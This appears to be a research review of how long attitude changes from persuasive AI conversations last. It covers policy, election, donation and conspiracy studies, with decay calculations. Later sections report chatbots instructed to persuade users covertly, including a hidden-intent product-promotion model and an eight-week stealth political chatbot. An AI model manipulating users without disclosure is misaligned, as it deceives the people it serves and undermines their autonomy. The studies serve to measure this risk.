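The one-month result comes from the first of three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a project of several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 29,560 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a policy issue, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but across the whole project the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

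The researchers recontacted participants a month later and estimated how much of GPT-4o's effect remained. They made separate estimates for two rounds of conversation, one covering ten issues and the other nearly 700. In the first round, some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of chatting.

| Effect compared with the control group, in points (95% interval) | Immediate | One month later | Retention |
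|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| Conversation, nearly 700 issues | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| Written message, ten issues | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

One strength of these retention estimates is that the immediate and later figures for the conversations come from the same people. Those people also seem to have been fairly typical, since GPT-4o's immediate effect among everyone in the experiment was 8.4 points, only slightly smaller than among those who came back.

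The return rate is less clear. The paper gives attrition of 3.5 percent for the first round and 1.7 percent for the second, but these figures cover only people who left during the original session, not people who missed the later survey. The regression for the second round has about 19,000 observations. Roughly two thirds of the original participants returned if each observation is a person, or closer to a third if each person contributed two observations, one from each survey.

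Some press coverage said that about half of the effect had lasted in Britain, but both the preprint and the version published in *Science* give 36 and 42 percent. The press figure may have come from the result for the written message, the only one near one half, or from rounding 42 percent up generously.

On the first day, conversation's effect was 2.9 points larger than the written message's, which the researchers present as evidence that dialogue is an especially persuasive format. A month later, the effect was 3.2 points for conversation and 3.0 for the message. The fall in conversation's lead, 2.8 points, was statistically significant (interval 0.5 to 5.2). The estimate for the message is imprecise, so conversation may still have been ahead by a point or two, but most of its advantage seems to have gone within a month. This fits the HPV vaccine trial, in which GPT-4o's effect lasted no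 better than a leaflet's, and is further evidence against the idea that people hold a view for longer because they reached it by talking.

### Methods tested only on the first day

The researchers mainly wanted to find out what makes a model more persuasive, and they found two methods that worked well. The first was telling models to present as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. The second was reward modelling. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, had the first model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9.

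They tested reward modelling only in the second and third experiments, for which they report no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the extra persuasion lasts as long as the rest. They estimate that a model combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but it is also unknown how long those shifts would last. Applying the one-month retention rates to the average would leave about 6 points, but that assumes stronger and weaker persuasion fade at the same rate. Conversation was more persuasive than the written message, and their effects did not fade at the same rate.

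The instruction to use facts is a different case, because the researchers also assigned it at random in the first experiment. They report only one retention figure per round for all instructions combined, but the project's data are public, so someone could compare retention across instructions. This would be worth doing because the instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Opinions based on false claims may be less likely to last if people later learn the truth.

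### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about candidates were harder to move than opinions about policy, at least in the United States. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study in *Nature*, put the shift at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. People who opposed the model's candidate moved more. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

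The researchers repeated the experiment during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, one of them told Science in Poland in *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. They again chose at random which of the two main candidates the model would support. Voters in those countries shifted by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also moved people by more than 10 points. Americans had heard about Harris and Trump for months or years, so a few more arguments may have made little difference to them, whereas few voters had settled views on psychedelics. This would explain the large shifts in Canada and Poland only if voters there also had less settled views, which is possible, but these figures don't measure that.

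Vargiu and Nai write that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, which they take as evidence that the initial shifts were not volatile or inconsequential. This fraction is the persistence coefficient for the United States, not the comparison between randomly assigned groups. They mention no separate retention figure for Canada or Poland, and the American figure may not apply there. If it did, about 3 points would have remained, which a moderately sized follow-up could detect.

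In the United States, a third of the 2-to-3-point shift is at most 1 point. Even the British project, with thousands of returning participants, would barely have detected a difference that small. Scientific American reported that many participants still felt persuaded a month later, but such a small average shift cannot show how many people kept a new view.

If a conversation's effect is still one point after a month, it may have about as much influence as a political advertisement that someone has just seen. Vargiu and Nai give less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how far such advertising shifts vote choices. The comparison is rough because the conversation's effect is measured on a preference scale and the advertisement's in vote share. Advertising effects may also fade, so a fair comparison would recontact both groups.

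Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press summary. The measured immediate effect is too small if this put them on their guard, and too large if it produced a demand effect, which would probably have weakened by the follow-up.

### AI against lay people, debaters and canvassers

The longest follow-up of conversations with a language model appears in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The June 2026 version covered only the original sessions. The researchers recontacted participants in September and added the results in a revision.

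The researchers wanted to learn whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. In three experiments, 4,055 people had 16,088 text conversations about ten British policy proposals. A website matched each person at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers did not say which partners were human. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

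The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to champions:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Immediate effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
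| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a training partner | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, earned more for each conversation the closer their effect came to the AI's, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human in the first two experiments separately, and no estimate was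 higher than the AI average.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait as long as a debater and write messages of similar length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). These limits also cut the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

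If the elaboration likelihood model is right that careful thought makes attitudes last, this result is a reason to expect AI persuasion to fade faster. Someone who receives 300 words every few moments has less time to examine each claim than someone who waits a minute and a half for two or three sentences.

### The September 2026 follow-up

The researchers invited everyone back and asked them to rate each issue they had discussed. Of the 4,055 people, 2,782 (about 69 percent) replied. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments, five months for the experiment with canvassers, and ten months overall.

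| | Immediate effect in points | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Both columns cover the same conversations, so the ratios show how much of each effect lasted. At follow-up, AI's effect was still statistically significant, and the humans' was not. AI's lead over the humans was also still significant, at 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4), down from more than 5 points on the day of the conversations.

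The interval for AI's lead over humans is narrower than the interval for either effect because the control group was small. The first two experiments had 1,547 control conversations and 6,489 conversations with the unrestricted AI. The researchers subtract the same control ratings from both the AI and the human results, so an error in those ratings shifts both effects equally and cancels out of the difference between them. The evidence that AI was still more persuasive than humans is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that AI still had an effect at all.

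Dropout is a smaller worry than the long delay might suggest. About 69 percent of participants returned, close to the share who returned after two months in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, and return rates were similar whether people had talked to an AI or a human. AI's lead also held when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had tended not to return, and when they allowed for how far uneven dropout could have distorted the result. These checks address AI's lead over humans, but the 1.9-point figure also depends on who returned from the control group.

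The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable analysis.

Many participants had taken part several times, with an average of about four conversations each. Someone who had a control conversation in one experiment could have discussed the same issue with a persuader in a later one. Some of that later persuasion would then have affected the control group's follow-up ratings, making the remaining effect look smaller than it was. The researchers tested whether repeat participation had changed their original results and found that AI's lead also held in people's first sessions. But the problem could be larger after ten months, because the later conversations have already happened by then.

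The three estimates in the table are compatible with AI and human persuasion fading equally from different starting points, so they do not show that only AI persuasion lasts. If the humans had also kept 14 percent of their effect, 1.0 point would have remained, which is well inside their interval. AI's lead would then have been 0.8 points, also inside its interval. The researchers say only that AI retained at least as large a share of its effect, which fits the estimates, but the true shares are uncertain. Still, the estimates show no sign of the faster fading that the elaboration theory would predict.

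The comparison also leaves out in-person canvassing, the setting in which human persuasion has the best record of lasting. The researchers cite earlier field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through longer personal conversations. The canvassers in their own experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they were typing to strangers who did not know whether they were talking to a human. A result for typed messages is weak evidence about whether a chatbot's influence would outlast that of a canvasser's visit.

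### A second chance to donate

A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Each of 2,888 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had a control conversation. They could then donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

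About four and a half months later, the researchers gave those who returned a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to a fundraiser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence.

This means that at most about a third of AI's original lead in donations could have remained. It does not show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. If the lead had shrunk to 14 percent of its original size, as AI's effect on attitudes did, 2 pence would have been left, and this experiment could easily have missed that. A second donation is also an imperfect test of whether someone still cares about the charity, because a person who gave the first time might refuse the second time if they feel they have done their part.

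### Most of the effect gone, some of it still detectable

After ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk by about 85 percent, to 1.9 points, but was still statistically significant. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. With a quarter as many participants, the same 1.9-point effect would have had a confidence interval twice as wide, from about −1 to 5, and the researchers would have reported no detectable effect.

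The interval also leaves the amount retained rather uncertain, at anywhere from 3 to 26 percent if the starting effect is taken as 12.9 points. An average of 1.9 points could mean that almost everyone had moved very slightly, or that one person in 20 had kept a shift of 38 points while everybody else had returned to their original views. The second would matter more to a campaign, because a person who has moved 38 points may well vote differently.

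One conversation, typically of 14 minutes, still had a measurable effect after months of ordinary political news and argument. The researchers think that inattentive answers or a wish to please them would not easily explain this. People who worry about AI persuasion can reasonably stress how short a conversation produced the lasting effect. Their argument is weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have reflected a real change of mind.

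Sceptics can argue from the same numbers that 2 points out of 100 is very little for 14 minutes of full attention. They also doubt that many people would give a political chatbot that much attention without being paid. Zhongren Chen and colleagues at Yale, whose work PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes, measured immediate and longer-term attitude change and concluded that the real-world impact is substantially limited because it is hard to get large numbers of people to engage. The Oxford and AI Security Institute researchers largely accept this. They write that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and that the conditions in their experiments would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Experiments with paid participants cannot settle the matter, though an eight-week field experiment comes closer.

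Part of the disagreement is about timing. The ten-month figure is almost irrelevant to a campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election, and even the one-month figure of 36 to 42 percent probably understates how much of the effect would remain on polling day. The discouraging ten-month figure is the better guide for a group that wants the public to support a policy for years.

The researchers note that people may talk to AI many times, and that nobody yet knows whether further conversations would renew the effect or add to it. If each conversation left a lasting effect of 1.9 points, ten would together leave a larger effect than one conversation has on the day it takes place. But ten might leave no more than one if people had already heard the arguments that could persuade them. Opponents could also use the same models to argue back, which nobody did in the experiments.

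## How fast the effects fade, and whether the persistence is real

About 40 percent of AI's effect on British political attitudes remained after one month, and about 15 percent remained after ten months in a different project. The loss may slow down and leave a lasting remainder, or the two projects may be too different to compare. Follow-ups on other topics help to decide between these explanations, as long as readers note what each study compared the persuaded group with.

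### The retention figures side by side

The table starts with the shortest follow-up times. The ranges in brackets are rough because they come from dividing the interval around the later effect by the immediate effect, which ignores uncertainty in the immediate effect.

| Study and topic | Interval | Compared with | People recontacted | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett and Tangen, psychology myths | 10 days | Control conversation | Fewer than 375 | 84% |
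| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 14 days | Control conversation | About 350 of 400 | 102% (51% to 149%) |
| Lyu and colleagues, moral outlook | 2 weeks | Model with the opposite outlook | 124 | 57% deontological, 83% utilitarian |
| Hornsey and colleagues, climate scepticism | 2 weeks | Press release | Up to 333 | None detected |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British policy | 1 month | No persuasive conversation | Unclear, from 29,560 | 36% (24% to 48%) and 42% (32% to 51%) |
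| Czarnek and colleagues, climate reservations | 1 month | Control conversation | Up to 1,947 | 35% to 40% |
| Lin and colleagues, American election | Over 1 month | Randomly assigned groups | Unclear, from about 2,300 | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | 5 to 6 weeks | Persistence coefficient | 896 of 1,224 | 49% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV vaccine (standard chatbot) | 45 days | No message | 893 of 1,297 | 31% (−1% to 62%) |
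| Corbett and Tangen, psychology myths | 2 months | Control conversation | Fewer than 375 | 58% |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theory discussed | 2 months | Persuaded group's own first-day ratings | 529 of 774 | About 100% (87% or more) |
| Costello and colleagues, other theories believed | 2 months | Control conversation | 529 of 774 | 88% (38% to 138%) |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, British policy | 5 to 10 months | Control conversation | 2,782 of 4,055 | 15% (3% to 26%) |

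In most estimates, between a quarter and two fifths of the original effect remains after four to seven weeks. This holds across topics as different as British policy, an American election, climate change and the HPV vaccine.

The higher figures at two months are for conspiracy theories and psychology myths. These effects may last longer because people hear fewer counter-arguments on these subjects in ordinary life. Someone who has changed their mind about immigration policy will probably hear the other side within days, but few people ever hear a new argument that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and measures, which could explain the gap.

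The 49 percent figure for antisemitic theories is less certain than it looks. In a pilot for their myth experiment, Corbett and Tangen found that people's ratings of the same statement, made ten days apart, had an average correlation of 0.73. If ratings of conspiracy theories are about as noisy, a persistence coefficient of roughly 0.4 could appear even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the groups directly suggests that some of the effect did last, but it is unclear how much.

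### What the political results imply about decay

The following calculation does not come from any of the studies. It shows what kind of decay would produce both political results.

Suppose first that the decay is exponential, so that the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every month. The share left after t days is then

share left = 2^(−t / h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining effect to disappear. The midpoint of the two one-month figures is 39 percent, which gives a half-life of about 22 days. Ten months is nearly 14 half-lives, so less than a hundredth of one percent should remain. An immediate effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but the researchers measured 1.9 points. Even the bottom of their interval, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times too high.

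Fitting the curve to the ten-month result doesn't work either. A half-life of about 110 days would leave 15 percent of the effect after ten months, but it would also leave 83 percent after one month, about twice the share measured at the one-month follow-up.

The results are compatible if part of the effect fades within weeks and the rest fades slowly or not at all:

share left = (1 − s) × 2^(−t / fast half-life) + s × 2^(−t / slow half-life)

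Here s is the share of the effect that fades slowly. Two results cannot determine three unknown numbers, so many versions of this curve fit both results. The table compares two of these versions with the single half-life.

| Curve | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the effect has a half-life of 22 days | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% has a half-life of 17 days, 15% is permanent | 39% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
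| 70% has a half-life of 11 days, 30% has a half-life of 9.7 months | 39% | 25% | 15% | 5% |

The last two curves differ widely at two years, but nobody has followed people for that long. A survey at three months could help to tell the curves apart, but it would need to be large because, for an immediate effect of 12.9 points, they differ by only one point at that stage. By comparison, the interval around the ten-month result is almost three points wide.

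The calculation also assumes that both projects measured the same process, although their samples, issues and models differed. The later project mostly used newer models, had a larger immediate effect, and combined people recontacted after about five months with people recontacted after about ten. If persuasion by the newer models fades much more slowly, the effect in each project could have faded with a constant half-life, which was longer in the later project.

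Studies that recontacted the same people twice avoid this problem, and they suggest that decay slows over time. In the HPV trial, the leaflet's effect fell to 45 percent of its original size in 15 days. At a constant rate of decay, about 1.2 points would have remained at 45 days, but the researchers measured 5.9 (interval 2.1 to 9.7). The standard chatbot's results were similar but less precise. In the myth experiment, projecting the AI tutor's effect forward from day 10 at a constant rate would leave about 35 percent at two months, but 58 percent remained. Both studies are small, but a single half-life fits neither well.

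### Dropout and drift in the control group

Selective dropout can make an effect look more lasting than it is, even when both groups return at similar rates, because different kinds of people may leave each group. When return rates differ, researchers can calculate Lee bounds. They remove the surplus returners from the group with the higher return rate, once by dropping the people with the highest ratings and once by dropping those with the lowest. Costello and colleagues did this for the follow-up to their Kirk experiment, in which about 86 percent of the persuaded group and 82 percent of the others returned. The estimated reduction in general conspiracy beliefs was 3.3 points, but the bounds ran from 1.1 to 5.7 points, and allowing for sampling error widened the range to include zero. So even a small gap in return rates can make a small effect hard to interpret.

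The ten-month result is less vulnerable to dropout. About 31 percent of participants did not return. If all of them had gone back to their original views and the estimate for the others is correct, the average effect would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9. Dropout could erase the effect only if the missing people had moved away from the AI's position, or if the people who returned from the control group were unusual in a way that those who returned from the AI group were not.

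Drift in the control group is simpler to correct, by subtracting it. Most of the comparisons in the table are adjusted this way, but the main two-month result from the 2024 conspiracy experiment is not. If its control group drifted down by five or six points, as the antisemitism study's seems to have done, retention would be about three quarters rather than 100 percent.

### Politeness and remembered answers

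Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, could also create false persistence. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research that found little sign of these effects in anonymous online experiments. They also consider it implausible that participants would still remember one or two months later what the researchers wanted.

This argument is even stronger for the ten-month political result. Participants had discussed an average of about four issues, so anyone who wanted to please the researchers would have had to remember which side the AI had taken on each. The argument is weaker when the question makes the desired answer obvious. Someone who sees their own conspiracy theory again on a survey, or who is asked whether they accept that they might be wrong, can guess what the researchers hope to hear without remembering the chat.

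Demand effects can also make real persuasion seem to fade faster than it does. If 3 of the 12.9 points measured on the first day were politeness that had vanished by the follow-up, the real immediate effect would be 9.9 points, and the remaining 1.9 points would be 19 percent of it instead of 15 percent. Politeness that wears off is therefore a reason to doubt some of the immediate effect, but not the effect that remains at the follow-up.

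People may also remember the rating they gave last time and repeat it to seem consistent. The persuaded group would repeat its lower ratings and the control group its higher ones, so the gap between them would remain even if nobody still held the new view. This is unlikely over ten months, since few people remember where they put a slider, but it is a serious possibility over two weeks, as with the repeated moral dilemmas.

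Asking new questions avoids this problem, because participants have no earlier answers to repeat. Costello and colleagues asked about later events in their follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments, with mixed results. The Trump result held up after they adjusted for which participants returned, but the Kirk dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about the church shooting. The evidence for persistence is therefore weaker when remembered answers cannot explain it. But to show an effect on these questions, participants also had to extend their scepticism to a new event, which is harder than keeping a changed view of the original one.

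### Decay that small samples miss

Some studies that found no significant decay were too small to detect it reliably. The humility experiment, for example, had 400 participants. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 1,200 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 40 percent drop in the effect.

In the moral outlook study, the utilitarian group's scores fell somewhat, but the fall could be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.116, meaning that a change at least this large would appear about one time in nine if there were no real decay. Lyu and colleagues describe the effect as having "remained stable", which is less accurate because it leaves out the fall.

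Small samples can also hide an effect that persists, as may have happened in Hornsey and colleagues' climate study. The best way to avoid both mistakes is to report retention with its interval, because the interval shows which amounts of decay the data rule out.

### Why some of the change lasts

None of these problems easily explains all of the remaining effect, especially in the ten-month study. Several psychological mechanisms might explain why a short conversation has such a lasting effect.

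The elaboration likelihood model attributes lasting change to careful thought about the arguments. The psychologists Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty found in 1992 that new attitudes lasted longer in people who enjoy thinking. The evidence from AI conversations is less clear.

Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* showed few signs of examining the AI's claims closely. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The researchers suggest that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Under the elaboration model, this is a shortcut, and the resulting persuasion should fade unusually fast. The follow-up did not find this. Either people were thinking more carefully than it seemed, or persuasion can last for months without much careful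 thought.

Another possibility is that people keep the new view as long as they remember the facts that supported it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If people were persuaded by those claims, the effect should fade as they forget them. Forgetting is usually fast at first and slower later, which matches the pattern in the political results.

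Remembered facts cannot explain all of the persistence, though. Two months after the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, people remained more sceptical of theories they had not discussed with the AI. A fact about the Kennedy assassination gives no direct reason to doubt a theory about the moon landings. The myth experiment fits the memory account better, because the tutor changed only the belief it had discussed.

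People might also adjust their overall judgement as they take in each argument, and keep that judgement after forgetting the arguments. Political scientists call this online processing, where "online" means "at the time". This is probably the easiest way to explain an effect after ten months, because the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation in the first two experiments, and few participants could have remembered many of them for that long. A general increase in suspicion of conspiracy theories would also explain why scepticism spread to other theories.

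However, online processing alone does not explain why about 85 percent of the effect disappeared. Both accounts may be partly right, with remembered facts producing the part that fades quickly and a changed judgement producing the part that lasts. The decay curve alone cannot confirm this, because it would look the same if a few people kept their whole change of mind while everyone else returned to their old view.

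There is no sign that persuasion grows after the conversation. Psychologists have described a sleeper effect, in which people forget that they distrusted the source of an argument and later become more persuaded by it. Costello and colleagues looked in the Kirk follow-up for a delayed effect that was not explained by the change on the first day, and found nothing significant.

Researchers could separate the explanations by reminding a random half of the returning participants of the facts they had read, then asking everyone to rate the belief again. If the reminder restored most of the lost effect, forgetting probably caused the decay. Before giving any reminder, researchers could also ask participants what they remembered. If people who remembered nothing still held the new view, that would support the explanation that their judgement had changed.

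### Canvassers and television advertisements

Whether 15 percent after ten months is a lot depends partly on how well other kinds of persuasion last. The human persuaders in the same study are the closest comparison, but the best evidence that human persuasion can last comes from in-person conversations.

In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied conversations of about ten minutes in which canvassers in Miami talked with voters at their doors and encouraged them to imagine how transgender people experience prejudice. A control group talked about recycling. Among 501 voters, the conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. They also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, even after the researchers showed voters counter-arguments, a harder test that the standard AI experiment does not include.

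In a later study, *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers who only presented arguments did not change attitudes. Canvassers who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, had a small effect that lasted at least four months.

Language models showed the reverse pattern on the first day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models told to use deep canvassing, the canvassers' approach, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The effects of stories may be smaller at first but last longer, but the published retention figures do not separate results by instruction.

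The effects of television advertising seem to fade much faster. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), by Alan Gerber and colleagues, describes an experiment in the 2006 Texas governor's race. The campaign of the incumbent, Rick Perry, let the researchers randomize when its advertisements began in different areas and how often they ran. The researchers tracked voters' preferences through daily telephone interviews. The advertisements had a strong effect, but most of it disappeared within a week or two. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the advertisements had briefly brought certain thoughts to mind (priming) rather than changing people's overall judgement of the candidate.

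An effect that is still detectable after five to ten months has clearly lasted longer than the effects of advertisements, but the studies also differed in other ways. A participant in the AI study typically spent 14 minutes reading and replying, far longer than an advertisement lasts, and gave an opinion on a policy rather than a candidate. The comparison with canvassing is also uncertain, because canvassers changed attitudes for at least three months and the AI study did not measure them at three months. A fair comparison would assign people at random to a canvasser's visit, an AI conversation or a series of advertisements about the same issue, and survey everyone on the same dates.

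## Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic the researchers picked. People who use a chatbot at home choose the topic themselves, can stop whenever they like, and hear other views between conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the large British experiments, says it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have the long, information-filled conversations that were most persuasive.

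Everyday use also allows repetition, which a single experimental session does not. The effect of one argument may mostly fade within a month, but a chatbot that someone consults every day could make the argument again. Researchers have to follow people through weeks of ordinary use to learn whether repetition makes up for the lack of attention.

### An eight-week field experiment

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered chatbot experiment of this kind, with 3,160 participants randomly assigned to three groups. Joshua Kalla also co-wrote the canvassing studies.

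One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a conversation naturally turned to a particular economic policy, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them (covert persuasion). A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly argued its case.

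Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users to have overtly persuasive conversations.

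People's views on this policy changed a lot in the overt group, so stubborn opinions can't explain why the covert chatbot had so little effect.

The covert effect may even be zero. The abstract gives no confidence interval, but if the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for people's starting views could reduce that to around 0.05, which is still larger than the effect. But even the top of the wider range, about 0.12, is only a third of the overt effect, so the contrast between the two methods doesn't depend on the exact figure.

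The two effects may differ in how long after persuasion they were measured, as well as in size. The overt conversation came at the end, so if participants gave their opinions straight afterwards, 0.36 is an immediate effect. The covert effect is what remained after eight weeks of arguments, some of which had had weeks to fade. The abstract does not specify when participants answered the attitude questions, and it mentions no later follow-up. If the overt effect faded as it did in the British experiments, with about 40 percent left after one month and 15 percent after ten months, it would fall first to roughly 0.14, still well above the covert effect, and then to roughly 0.05, which would be hard to distinguish from it.

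### Rare openings or weak arguments

The covert chatbot's average effect of 0.034 could mean that it seldom had the chance to argue, because few people talk to a chatbot about economic policy, or that it argued often but hardly changed anyone's mind. If covert conversations were as persuasive as overt ones and their effects did not fade, this average would mean that only about one participant in ten had such a conversation. The abstract doesn't report how often the policy came up, so the published result fits both explanations.

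A survey experiment on inflation suggests that chatbot conversations offer few openings to change beliefs. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, recruited about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Even with a set subject, people mostly asked about their own household budgets. The conversation left their ideas about inflation largely unchanged, but the assistant's advice, usually to cut back, affected both their planned and actual spending. In ordinary use, where nobody sets the subject, people presumably ask about the merits of an economic policy even less often.

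How far Kalla's result generalizes depends partly on how often the policy came up. If it seldom did, a chatbot that steered conversations towards it might have had a larger effect, though at a greater risk of annoying users or being detected. A subject that people raise more often, such as health or a relationship, would also give a covert chatbot more opportunities to persuade. If the policy came up often and the arguments failed, neither steering nor a more common subject would increase the effect much.

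Persuading covertly could make a chatbot's arguments weaker, because someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet would notice 300 words of evidence about tax policy. In the British experiments, the number of factual claims was one of the best predictors of persuasion. But hiding the intent to persuade seems to help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, using 60 British policy issues chosen because AI had been highly persuasive on them in earlier work. Disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue.

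Other covert experiments have found that people often fail to notice the persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied chatbots that promoted particular products. When the researchers told the model to persuade, 17.9 percent of participants identified the bias. Only 9.5 percent did when the model was also told to hide its intent. Participants largely stuck with their choices even after the researchers revealed the persuasion. In the *Hidden Puppet Master* experiment, Shen and colleagues found that a model with a hidden aim could shift beliefs while giving everyday advice.

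Covert persuasion can therefore work when the user has come to discuss the subject on which the chatbot is meant to influence them. A shopper who asks which product to buy raises that subject in the first message and may have no firm preference. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, then argue against an opinion the person already held. This difference in starting point probably matters more than whether the subject is politics or shopping, although no experiment has varied the two separately.

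### What eight weeks can show about repetition

Kalla's result is evidence that a chatbot could not easily transform its users' political views by slipping in arguments over a couple of months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition, because none of the three groups received only one covert exposure to compare with the eight weeks. If the total effect was 0.034, it might have come from the first argument alone or from many tiny effects that added up.

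Comparing participants who raised the policy often with those who raised it once would not isolate the effect of repeated arguments, because people who keep asking about a policy differ from those who don't. They may care more about it or already be changing their minds. Researchers could instead randomly assign participants to three groups. The chatbot would argue at the first opportunity only with one group, at every opportunity with another, and at every opportunity for the first four weeks with the third, then stop. The third group would also show how quickly the effect of repeated arguments fades.

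The vaccine programmes that lasted several weeks provide little evidence about the effect of repetition, because none of them varied it while keeping everything else the same.

### Slanted summaries and compounding

If a chatbot's ordinary answers lean to one side, it can influence people even when no one has told it to. Yale researchers tested a version of this in a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, using slanted AI summaries of historical events. They found small effects on readers' opinions and suggested that such effects could compound.

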